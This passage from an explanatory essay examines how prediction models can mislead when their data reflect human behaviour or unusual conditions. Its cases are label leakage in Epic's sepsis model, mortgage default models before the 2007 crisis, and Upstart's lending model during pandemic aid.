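Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that gave a high score to patients with a culture order and a low score to everyone else would catch 80% of the cases, with an AUROC of 0.85. But a doctor would already have suspected sepsis in all 40 patients it caught. Before the orders, the model would give every patient the same low score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

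Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome. Epic made the problem worse by dating the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, which means a model can score well by recognising the steps that lead up to the intervention.

As with chest drains, external validation may not expose this shortcut, because doctors everywhere order cultures when they suspect sepsis. The shortcut could also stop working once a hospital relied on the model. If doctors waited for an alert before ordering a culture, the model would no longer receive the order that raises the score.

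### The timing test

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this shortcut using the times of clinicians' orders in Michigan's records. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

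The researchers took the model's highest score for each stay, first using all the scores and then only those from before a given event:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before a blood culture order as well | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 5% |

The 0.87 figure has little clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis. In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of stays that involved sepsis, so choosing patients at random would have worked as well. The model also caught only 20% of cases in that row, compared with 38% when the researchers counted every score from before patients met the criteria.

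Some of this decline would occur without a shortcut, because a model has less information early in a stay and patients may not yet be visibly ill. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model lost 0.09 without using orders, so perhaps only the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 loss reflects its use of doctors' behaviour.

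The highest-score method can also distort the result. A patient with more readings has more chances of a high one. If a model produced random, independent scores, with n readings for each patient with sepsis and m for each patient without it, then

AUROC = n/(n + m)

because the highest of all n + m readings is equally likely to be any of them. With 20 readings for the sepsis patients and 60 for the others, random scores would have an AUROC of 0.25. With the numbers reversed, it would be 0.75. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the effect is smaller in practice.

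At Michigan, the typical sepsis patient met the criteria 5 hours after admission, while a stay without sepsis typically lasted 86 hours. Counting scores over a longer period for patients without sepsis would lower the AUROC, which could help explain a figure below 0.5.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) offer a correction in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They applied a different sepsis model to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin and paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it. They counted both patients' scores only up to the hour when the latter became septic, which raised the AUROC under the highest-score method.

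A hospital can combine the Michigan test with the Berlin correction using its own logs:

1. Export every score the model produced, with its time, for all patients over several months.
2. Date each case of sepsis using a published clinical definition instead of billing codes.
3. Find the first order for a blood culture, lactate test, antibiotic or intravenous fluid in each case. Set the cut-off at that order or at the onset of sepsis, whichever came first.
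4. Pair each patient without sepsis with a sepsis patient who reached the cut-off after a similar or shorter time in hospital, and stop counting at the same hour for both.
5. Calculate the AUROC from the highest score before the cut-off, along with the positive predictive value and the share of cases caught at the threshold staff will use.
6. Repeat the calculation on the same patients with the cut-off at the onset of sepsis, ignoring the orders.
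7. Put a simple model based on vital signs through the same steps.

If the purchased model's performance drops much more than the simple model's when the cut-off moves back to the first order, the purchased model probably relies on the orders. If both drop by about the same amount, the early records may contain too little information for either model. In both cases, the results after step 5 show how well the purchased model performs when a warning would give the staff new information.

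The test needs no access to the model's code or inputs, and it would work for any condition that doctors investigate before they can confirm it. For example, the kidney injury model that Google stress-tested could be checked against the time of the first extra creatinine measurement. But an order is only a rough marker of suspicion, because doctors may be worried for some time before ordering anything, and they order some lactate tests routinely.

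### Whether a late alert can still help

An alert could speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised study of emergency patients whom the first version of Epic's model had flagged. Staff saw the warnings for only one of the two groups, and patients in that group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have shortened the wait for antibiotics that a doctor had already decided to give.

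Other results are mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not reduce the time to antibiotics. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing alerts, but that study compared periods before and after the change and identified cases from billing codes. If staff had begun to notice and record more mild sepsis, the death rate would have fallen even without better care.

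The timing test therefore shows whether the model adds to what doctors already know, but not whether a hospital should use the alerts. A hospital that only wants to speed up treatment for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis could send a reminder whenever someone orders a blood culture, without using a predictive model.

### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Citing company documents, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data. The new version combines many decision trees, and its inputs still include procedures and the medications patients have received, which reflect doctors' decisions.

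Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to local data. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. They then repeated the analysis using scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

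| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before clinicians acted | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 in the timing test, which is good evidence that the new version does not depend heavily on orders. Among the patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

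The redesign explains only part of the difference between these figures and the 0.63 from 2021. The new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and it used a different definition of sepsis. The first version was still running in the background at all four systems, and its AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at every site, but by less than a comparison with the 2021 study would suggest.

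The alerts were live during this study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture, antibiotics and signs of organ failure. An alert that prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could therefore make the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect unlikely.

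Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem with a silent trial, in which the model scored patients in real time but staff did not see the scores. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own encounters and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A vendor and a hospital could therefore report different figures for the same scores without either making a mistake.

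The AUROC of 0.89 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. With the lactate cutoff, another measure, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Losing important information should have lowered both measures, so the lower AUROC may not mean that the model had relied on doctors' suspicions.

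A change in which patients were counted could explain why the AUROC fell and the positive predictive value rose. If the calculation kept only patients who had a lactate test, it would have left out many people with minor complaints. The remaining patients would be harder to tell apart, which lowers the AUROC, but a larger share of them would have sepsis, which raises the positive predictive value. In their version of the test, Wong, Currey and colleagues kept patients who had no lactate order, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.02. The figure of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that the new model relies on doctors' suspicions.

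The mix of patients also affects the headline AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Zech and colleagues found a similar effect when they pooled X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should look at results for admitted patients.

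### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Most of these AUROCs use one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with each alert. Suppose a patient triggers six alerts over two uneventful days and a seventh four hours before developing sepsis. The model gets credit for one success when results are counted by patient, but counting by prediction adds six false alarms.

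*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the model both per patient and per prediction. It used 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where the model was running silently and without local tuning. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At an alert threshold of 25, there were about 6 false alarms for each correct alert when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction.

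In the per-patient method, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, ignoring any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay, which typically lasted only 4.7 hours. A stay of that length has about 19 readings, compared with up to 32 in an eight-hour window, so independent random scores could have an AUROC of up to about 0.63 by the formula above. At Michigan in 2024, the same method probably made the model look worse, because the patients without sepsis had the longer stays.

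To calculate the per-prediction figure, Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours. At each hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. They then averaged the hourly results.

Other studies of the second version also scored individual predictions but found much higher AUROCs: 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, and 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems when the researchers looked 12 hours ahead. Local tuning may explain part of the gap. Those studies also pooled predictions from all hours of the stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were far more common in the first two hours than later. A model could therefore do better than chance in a pooled comparison just by giving new arrivals higher scores,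 which would not help it in an hour-by-hour comparison.

Hospitals often mute alerts for a time after one has fired. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, and the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced alerts that would have come closer to onset. Some of those early alerts may still have been useful, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false under an eight-hour limit.

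The figure a hospital should use depends on what staff do with the scores. If a high score puts a patient on a list that a nurse reviews for the rest of the stay, the hospital should use the result per patient. If each high score interrupts a doctor, it needs the result per prediction, calculated with its planned muting rule.

### What the redesign did not fix

Thresholds do not transfer between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms if it had used Michigan's. The scores are also not probabilities. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no threshold produced a positive predictive value above 50%.

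Performance also varies with the patients a hospital treats. The second version did worse at the two health systems made up only of large referral centres, which treat more complicated cases and more sepsis that begins after admission. The first version had a similar weakness across nine hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

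The second version is of little use for some of the fastest cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because the scores are unreliable without one. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count. The researchers excluded these patients, so the published AUROCs don't cover them.

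False alarms remain the main practical problem. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, staff at the four systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Muting reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the first version's alerts or hospitals switched them off. An AUROC of 0.90 would not prevent that from happening again.

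Because Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, it counts only patients whom a clinician eventually suspected and treated. Timing tests based on it show that the second version often warns before doctors act, but not whether it finds patients whom doctors would never have treated. To learn that, specialists would have to read the full records of a sample of patients, including some whom the model flagged but nobody treated.

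Many hospitals have not moved to the new version. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Epic had responded to earlier criticism by telling Becker's Hospital Review, in *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, that the published results did not reflect the updated model. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help hospitals still using the first version.

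Duke University Hospital took a different approach with Sepsis Watch, a neural network that its staff began building into emergency care in 2016. A team from several professions designed the workflow around the model before it went live. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that in a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and the system rated another 7 as high risk. Staff could realistically review that many patients.

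Researchers later tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, and it performed well at all four. This is a stronger result than the first Epic model's outside the institutions where it was developed. But Epic's second version also does best on emergency patients, and the inputs to Sepsis Watch include medications, so a hospital considering Sepsis Watch would need to run the timing test on it too.

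## Mortgage default models before the 2007 crisis

The first Epic sepsis model could use doctors' suspicions because hospitals recorded the tests that doctors ordered. American mortgage data rarely included loan officers' suspicions, but those suspicions still affected the data because officers turned away some of the applicants they distrusted. A model trained on the remaining borrowers could be accurate partly because of this screening, which none of its inputs measured, and it could fail if lenders stopped screening. Some economists think this is one reason default models underestimated losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with recent credit problems. Others blame the forecasts of house prices.

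### What the models used and who relied on them

A default model estimates the chance that a borrower will fall seriously behind on a loan, often within two years. Two of the most common inputs in the United States are the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio. The FICO score is a number based on a person's credit history, nearly always between 500 and 800, with higher scores for safer borrowers. It does not include income or savings. The loan-to-value ratio is the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Someone who borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house has a ratio of 95% and will owe more than the house is worth if its price soon falls by more than 5%.

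These numbers became more important as lenders stopped keeping the loans they made. In securitisation, a lender sells its loans, and a bank pools them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, report that the share of new subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. The investors never met the borrowers, so they depended on recorded facts. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) put those facts into statistical models to estimate how many loans in a pool would default.

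The agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to the part of a pool that would lose money only after other investors had absorbed the first losses. Suppose an agency expects 5.9% of the loans to default and investors to lose half the value of each defaulted loan. The expected loss is about 3% of the pool. If the agency requires the other investors to absorb three times that loss, the AAA investors are safe until losses reach about 9%. If 20% of the loans default, the pool loses 10% and the AAA investors lose money too.

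Institutions also relied on default models through capital rules. Basel II, a set of international banking standards, bases the capital a bank must hold against losses partly on default estimates from rating agencies or the bank's own models. A model that underestimates defaults can therefore leave a bank with too little capital. An index tracking AAA-rated subprime securities fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007.

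### Screening that the data left out

Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, which a lender can document and pass on to a buyer of the loan, from soft information, which it cannot. Soft information might include a loan officer's knowledge that an applicant is likely to lose their job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and 20 of them would default. Loan officers interview everyone and reject 15 of those 20. The lender makes 85 loans, of which 5 default, a rate of 5.9%. A model trained on these loans predicts a default risk of about 6% for that score, and the prediction holds on held-out loans from the same years. If the officers then stop interviewing, all 100 applicants get loans and 20 default. A check on the model's inputs would not detect a problem, because the applicants and their scores have not changed.

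The model estimates

P(default | score, loan approved)

This probability depends on how the lender approves loans, which none of the inputs describe. The 5.9% figure was correct in the same sense as the low recorded risk of pneumonia patients with asthma. Both depended on something people did that was missing from the data.

Selling loans gave lenders a reason to stop screening. Let α be the share of its loans that a lender sells, L its loss on each default it keeps, g its profit on each loan it sells, and c the cost of interviewing an applicant. If buyers pay the same price for every loan with the same score, screening the 100 applicants is worthwhile only when

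15(1 − α)L > 100c + 15αg

The left side is the loss the lender avoids on bad loans it would have kept. The right side is the cost of the interviews plus the profit the lender gives up by not making and selling bad loans. With invented values of L = $20,000, c = $500 and g = $2,000, screening is profitable if the lender sells less than about 76% of its loans. A lender that sells 35% gains $134,500 by screening, while one that sells 85% loses $30,500.

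Lenders can stop screening even when investors expect them to. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, buyers pay less for the loans because they expect this. A lender that kept screening could not prove it, so it could not charge more. But anyone who priced the loans with a default model fitted to earlier years would still pay too much.

The argument is an example of the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Statistical relationships in economic data partly reflect decisions people made under the conditions of the time. When a new policy or market changes those conditions, people decide differently, and the old relationship may no longer hold. Rajan and colleagues conclude that a longer history of loans would probably make a default model worse, because it would mix loans from before and after lenders changed their behaviour.

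### Tests on subprime loans

Databases do not record soft information, so Rajan and colleagues had to infer its disappearance from other patterns in records of securitised subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006.

Lenders who use soft information may charge different interest rates to two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio. If lenders stop collecting it, rates should follow the recorded numbers more closely. The score and the ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The standard deviation of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most, and by about 0.05 points a year for higher scores.

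Interest rates might also have followed credit scores more closely because the scores became more informative as data on subprime borrowers accumulated. But better scores should have made defaults easier to predict, and defaults became harder to predict. Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to loans made from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had fully documented their income and assets. They then ran an out-of-time test, which uses cases from a later period than the training data. The model underestimated defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, by a growing margin. It predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did.

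The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among loans made from 2003 onwards, they were also larger for borrowers with little documentation, about whom a loan officer would have had more to find out. Lenders made these loans in largely the same areas as loans with more documentation, so local economic trouble does not easily explain the gap, unless borrowers with little documentation were more vulnerable to it.

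As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the exercise within the years when lenders sold fewer loans. Models fitted to earlier loans with little documentation predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000 with an average error near zero. For fully documented loans, the average error was near zero in 1999 but 1.8 percentage points in 2000, which the researchers suggest may be because this part of the market changed sooner. The test is therefore good but imperfect evidence that the models worked until lenders began selling most of their loans.

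House prices also affected the later results. To measure their effect, the researchers refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, then added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan. No lender could have known that change in advance.

| Year of loan | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
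| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The figures are the percentage points by which the model underestimated the default rate. Including house prices reduced the refitted model's error by 41% for loans made in 2005 and 60% for those made in 2006, but made little difference for loans made from 2001 to 2004. The data ended in May 2008, when many of the 2006 loans were less than two years old, so the full error for that year was probably larger.

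Some of the remaining error may still be due to house prices. State averages hide steeper falls in some towns, and a model trained mostly on years of rising prices has seen few examples of how borrowers behave when prices fall. Lower borrowing costs for lenders are a less likely explanation. If they had led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, the range of interest rates lenders charged would have widened, but it narrowed.

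Another difficulty is that the data include only loans that lenders had sold, even in 1997. The screening argument works for these loans only if lenders did not know which ones they would keep. Rajan and colleagues say lenders commonly let investors choose at random from a basket of loans, which would have given lenders a reason to screen all of them.

In the published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) add that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This fits the idea that lenders had stopped using what they knew about a borrower to set the rate.

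### The case that house prices were the mistake

Foote and Willen (2017), in *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis*, defend the default models. They divide a forecast of losses into a default function, which gives the risk that a borrower with a certain amount of equity (the home's value minus the debt) will default, and a forecast of house prices. In their account, the default functions worked about as well as expected, but the price forecasts failed.

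A borrower who loses a job can sell the house to repay the loan only if the house is worth at least as much as the debt. From 2005 through 2007, about 1.75 million Americans moved from work into unemployment each month. While house prices were rising, most homeowners among them could avoid default by selling or refinancing. After prices fell, the same kind of job loss often led to default. The low default rates of the boom therefore depended on rising prices, whether or not they also depended on lenders' screening of borrowers.

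City figures that Foote and Willen cite show negative equity and unemployment acting together to cause default. Among owner-occupiers with plenty of equity, the default rate was almost the same in cities with the lowest unemployment (0.24%) and the highest (0.23%). Among those who owed more than 120% of their home's value, it was 0.86% where unemployment was lowest and 2.21% where it was highest.

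Their best evidence for the default functions is an August 2005 forecast by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman estimated that pools of subprime loans would lose a little over 17% of their value if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, a scenario it called "meltdown". That implied defaults on about a third of the loans. In July 2008, J.P. Morgan forecast almost the same loss for pools of loans from late 2005. Prices then fell further than in Lehman's scenario, and J.P. Morgan's estimate settled at about 23%.

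Investors could have accurately estimated the default rate for each house-price scenario and still expected far too few defaults. Suppose 6% of loans will default if prices rise and 33% if they fall sharply. An investor who gives the fall a 5% chance expects a default rate of about 7%. Rajan and colleagues cite research on analysts' reports suggesting that market participants considered a fall in prices unlikely.

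Lehman's success is still limited evidence. Lehman made one forecast of a pool's total loss, so errors for different kinds of borrower could have cancelled out. Its analysts could also draw on several years of loans made after 2000, whereas Rajan and colleagues deliberately used a model fitted without any. The forecast therefore does not show that a model from the 1990s would have worked with the right house prices.

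Falling house prices also cannot explain why Rajan and colleagues' model failed on loans made before 2005, because the national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. The most likely explanation is that borrowers with the same recorded characteristics became riskier after 2000, and that falling house prices then greatly increased the damage. The evidence that reduced screening made these borrowers riskier is good but indirect.

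### Failures outside the subprime market

If securitisation were the only problem, default models should have become reliable again after the market for subprime securities collapsed. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested this with millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 to borrowers of all kinds. They trained a separate model on each year's loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from every other year, including earlier ones. They measured

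error = 100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

A logistic regression trained on home-purchase loans from 2006 underestimated defaults on 2007 loans by 37%. For refinanced loans, the shortfall was more than 52%. The errors were larger when the training and test years were further apart. The model trained on purchase loans from 2007, the worst year, overestimated defaults on 2015 loans by 363%, and the model trained on 2015 loans underestimated defaults on 2007 loans by more than 84%.

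Kiefer and Mayock then added to the models the changes in house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment over the two years after each loan. This reduced the error for 2007 purchase loans in the model trained on 2006 loans from −37% to −12%. Even with this information, a model trained on 2009 loans overestimated defaults on 2015 loans by 42% for purchases and 52% for refinancing. By then, lenders were selling very few loans through the private securities that Rajan and colleagues studied, which took about 42% of new first mortgages in 2006 but only about 2% in the first nine months of 2019. The growth of those securities therefore cannot explain the later errors, though it may explain some of the earlier ones.

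Kiefer and Mayock offer a broader explanation. A high loan-to-value ratio matters because it makes negative equity more likely, and how much more likely depends on house prices. On a $200,000 house, a borrower with a $190,000 loan has $30,000 of equity if the price rises by 10%, and owes $10,000 more than the house is worth if it falls by 10%. A borrower with a $120,000 loan has positive equity in both cases. In a simplified form,

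effect of ratio on default = (effect of negative equity on default) × (effect of ratio on negative equity)

The first factor on the right could stay constant for decades while the second changes with the housing market. Kiefer and Mayock measured the second with a long-running survey of American households. Among homeowners surveyed in 1999, a loan-to-value ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of negative equity two years later. Among those surveyed in 2009, the difference was 5.3 points. If negative equity raised the risk of default by 20 points in both periods, a model would estimate that the same difference in the ratio added about 0.2 points of default risk in the first period and 1.1 in the second.

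The mortgage records show a change in the same direction. Among purchase loans from 2007, those with almost no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with a loan-to-value ratio below 60%. Among loans from 2016, the gap was 0.9 points. Borrowing too much does help to cause default, but the size of the effect depended on future house prices, so choosing causal inputs would not have solved the problem.

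Random forests can learn more complicated patterns than logistic regression, but they showed the same instability and did worse in most comparisons. One trained on purchase loans from 2007 predicted 543 defaults among purchase loans from 2015, of which 9,619 defaulted. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers counted predicted defaults. For the logistic model they added up the probabilities, but for the random forest they counted only loans that at least 70% of its decision trees classified as defaults. They had chosen this threshold using loans from 2004, and like the sepsis thresholds, it may not have transferred.

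Kiefer and Mayock also tried training on a mixture of economic conditions. To predict each year, they used the loans from all the other years. The table gives some of the errors for purchase loans:

| Year predicted | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, later economy known | Random forest, later economy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | +47% | −7% | +119% |
| 2007 | −55% | −4% | +216% |
| 2010 | +30% | +18% | +135% |
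| 2013 | +84% | +9% | −51% |
| 2016 | +62% | +5% | −86% |

Mixed training prevented the logistic model's most extreme errors. It did little for the random forest except prevent the most severe underestimates. The logistic model's result goes against Rajan and colleagues' warning about pooling loans from different periods, at least for purchase loans after 2004.

The error of only −4% for 2007 supports Foote and Willen, because it suggests that a stable default function existed for purchase loans, given the right economic forecast. But nobody could have fitted that model in 2007, because it was trained on loans made up to 2016 and given future house prices. Without the forecast, the mixed model missed more than half of the 2007 defaults.

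The results for refinanced loans are less encouraging. Even with information about the later economy, the mixed logistic model overestimated defaults by 303% for 2014 and 563% for 2015. The paper also reports identical errors with and without this information for 2006 and 2007, which may be a mistake in the table. The loans all date from before the pandemic, so the study cannot show how the models would have performed during it.

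### Warnings before 2007

The earliest warning was in mortgage interest rates. Each year, without waiting for defaults, a lender or rating agency could have calculated the share of the variation in rates that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained. That share rose especially fast after 2000. The rise alone would not have proved that lenders had stopped screening borrowers, because they might have been using better scores, but it would have justified checking whether they had.

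Experienced loan officers could have checked this by interviewing a random sample of approved borrowers. In the invented example, they would object to almost none of the 85 loans made with screening and to 15 of the 100 made without it. Each interview is expensive, but the review needs only a few hundred, and it measures the missing information directly.

The average credit score of securitised subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so a routine check on that input would have suggested that the loans were getting safer. Over the same period, the share of loans with little documentation rose from about 25% to about 45%, which was a better warning because it showed that lenders were collecting less information.

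Out-of-time testing would have shown that defaults were higher than predicted. By the end of 2003, two years of results existed for all the loans made in 2001, and the 1997–2000 model had underestimated their defaults. By the end of 2006, the two-year results for loans made in 2004 were also complete, with more than twice as many defaults as predicted. An institution needed to keep the old model running to see the whole change, because refitting each year hid part of it. It also needed separate results for loans with little documentation and for borrowers with low credit scores, where the error was largest.

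This test takes two years, so by the time the results for 2004 loans were complete, lenders had made all the loans of 2005 and 2006. Lenders could have found out sooner by comparing missed payments in the first six months of new loans with those on older loans at the same age. Basel rules also require banks to compare predicted with actual defaults, but that comparison is just as slow if the bank waits the full two years.

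A stress test like Lehman's was the useful check for house prices, because it let investors test whether a security would survive a national fall without having to predict one. Foote and Willen point out that analysts had data on how borrowers behaved when they owed more than their homes were worth, since prices had fallen in oil-producing states in the 1980s and in California and Massachusetts in the early 1990s.

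The rating agencies showed little sign of acting on such warnings in time. Rajan and colleagues compared the cushions protecting AAA investors in pools of loans from 2005 and 2006 with the errors of their default model. Riskier pools should have had larger cushions, but the relationship was weak at best. In November 2007, S&P raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% and made its model less dependent on the FICO score.

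Mortgage lenders have since removed another source of human judgement. In 2016 and 2017, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages, began accepting some loans without a new appraisal of the home. Regulators generally required a full appraisal for loans above $250,000 until 2019, when they raised the threshold to $400,000. Automated estimates of a home's value may be accurate enough to replace a visit, but their record comes partly from years when appraisers also checked the homes. Before dropping visits entirely, a lender could keep them for a random sample of loans and count how often the appraiser's findings would have changed the decision.

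## Upstart's lending model during and after pandemic aid

Mortgage default models had underestimated losses when house prices fell, but in 2020 consumer credit models overestimated them. American unemployment jumped from 3.5% to 14.7% that spring. Defaults on credit cards and other consumer loans had usually risen a few months after unemployment did, so lenders' models predicted a surge, but defaults fell.

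According to deRitis (2020), in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, people stop paying their debts when they lose their income, and unemployment had been a good stand-in for lost income. In 2020 the US government sent out stimulus cheques and extended unemployment benefits, so many households' incomes rose while jobs disappeared. Lenders also granted payment holidays, which let borrowers skip instalments without being marked as late. The relationship between unemployment and default therefore changed, and the same unemployment rate came with a much lower risk of default.

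The aid did not protect every kind of lender. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) cites a study of marketplace loans, which online platforms arrange between borrowers and outside funders. The study found that the probability of default rose from 5.6% before the pandemic to 7.9% during it. Upstart, an American marketplace lender, reported much better results.

### A good record in unusual years

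Suppose a model predicts that 10% of a group of borrowers will default, and aid cuts the rate to 5%. The lender looks cautious and its investors earn more than they expected. If developers retrain the model on those loans, it will predict 5% and pass a held-out test, because the held-out borrowers received the same aid. Once the aid ends and the rate returns to 10%, the lender has twice as many defaults as it priced for. Payment holidays make the problem harder to see because a borrower who cannot pay looks up to date until the holiday ends.

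People apply for personal loans on Upstart's website, mostly to pay off credit cards. Upstart's model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and partner banks make the loans. According to Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2022, the model used more than 1,500 variables and had trained on 44.4 million repayment events. The partner banks kept 30% of that year's loans, investors bought 60%, and Upstart funded the other 10%. Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees, and other institutions bore most of the losses when the model was wrong.

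Those institutions came to rely on the model quickly. Upstart's *2021 Annual Report* gives revenue of $849 million on 1,314,591 loans, 69% of them automated. Revenue had grown 264% in a year.

Upstart presented the pandemic as a test that its model had passed. *One Year Later*, an Upstart marketing paper by Keltner, compares the share of loan balances that were late or on a payment holiday. At the peak in May 2020, this share was nearly 16% across online personal lenders and just over 11% at Upstart, although Upstart's borrowers had lower credit scores on average. Upstart's risk tiers also separated borrowers better than credit scores did. The gap between the safest and riskiest tiers was about 6 percentage points, versus about 1 point between the highest and lowest credit score bands.

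Almost all of the rise at Upstart came from payment holidays, so the test mostly measured which borrowers asked for one. It could not show who would have defaulted without aid. Keltner acknowledges that economic shocks differ and warns against generalising from this one.

### Borrowers whom older models would have rejected

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) is the most detailed study of the model. Upstart supplied the data and employed Carmichael. The study covers 770,523 loans made between 2014 and early 2021, and compares Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that Upstart had developed in coordination with a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That model was a logistic regression that used income, loan amount and more than 1,400 variables from credit reports.

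The AUROC of Upstart's model was about 10% higher than the traditional model's. The traditional model would have rejected more than 30% of the borrowers with credit scores below 680 whom Upstart's model approved, and lending to them was at least as profitable as lending to people with higher scores. The researchers call these borrowers "invisible primes". Many had short credit histories, as recent graduates and immigrants often do. Among the inputs from outside the credit report, education had the most influence on the predicted risk.

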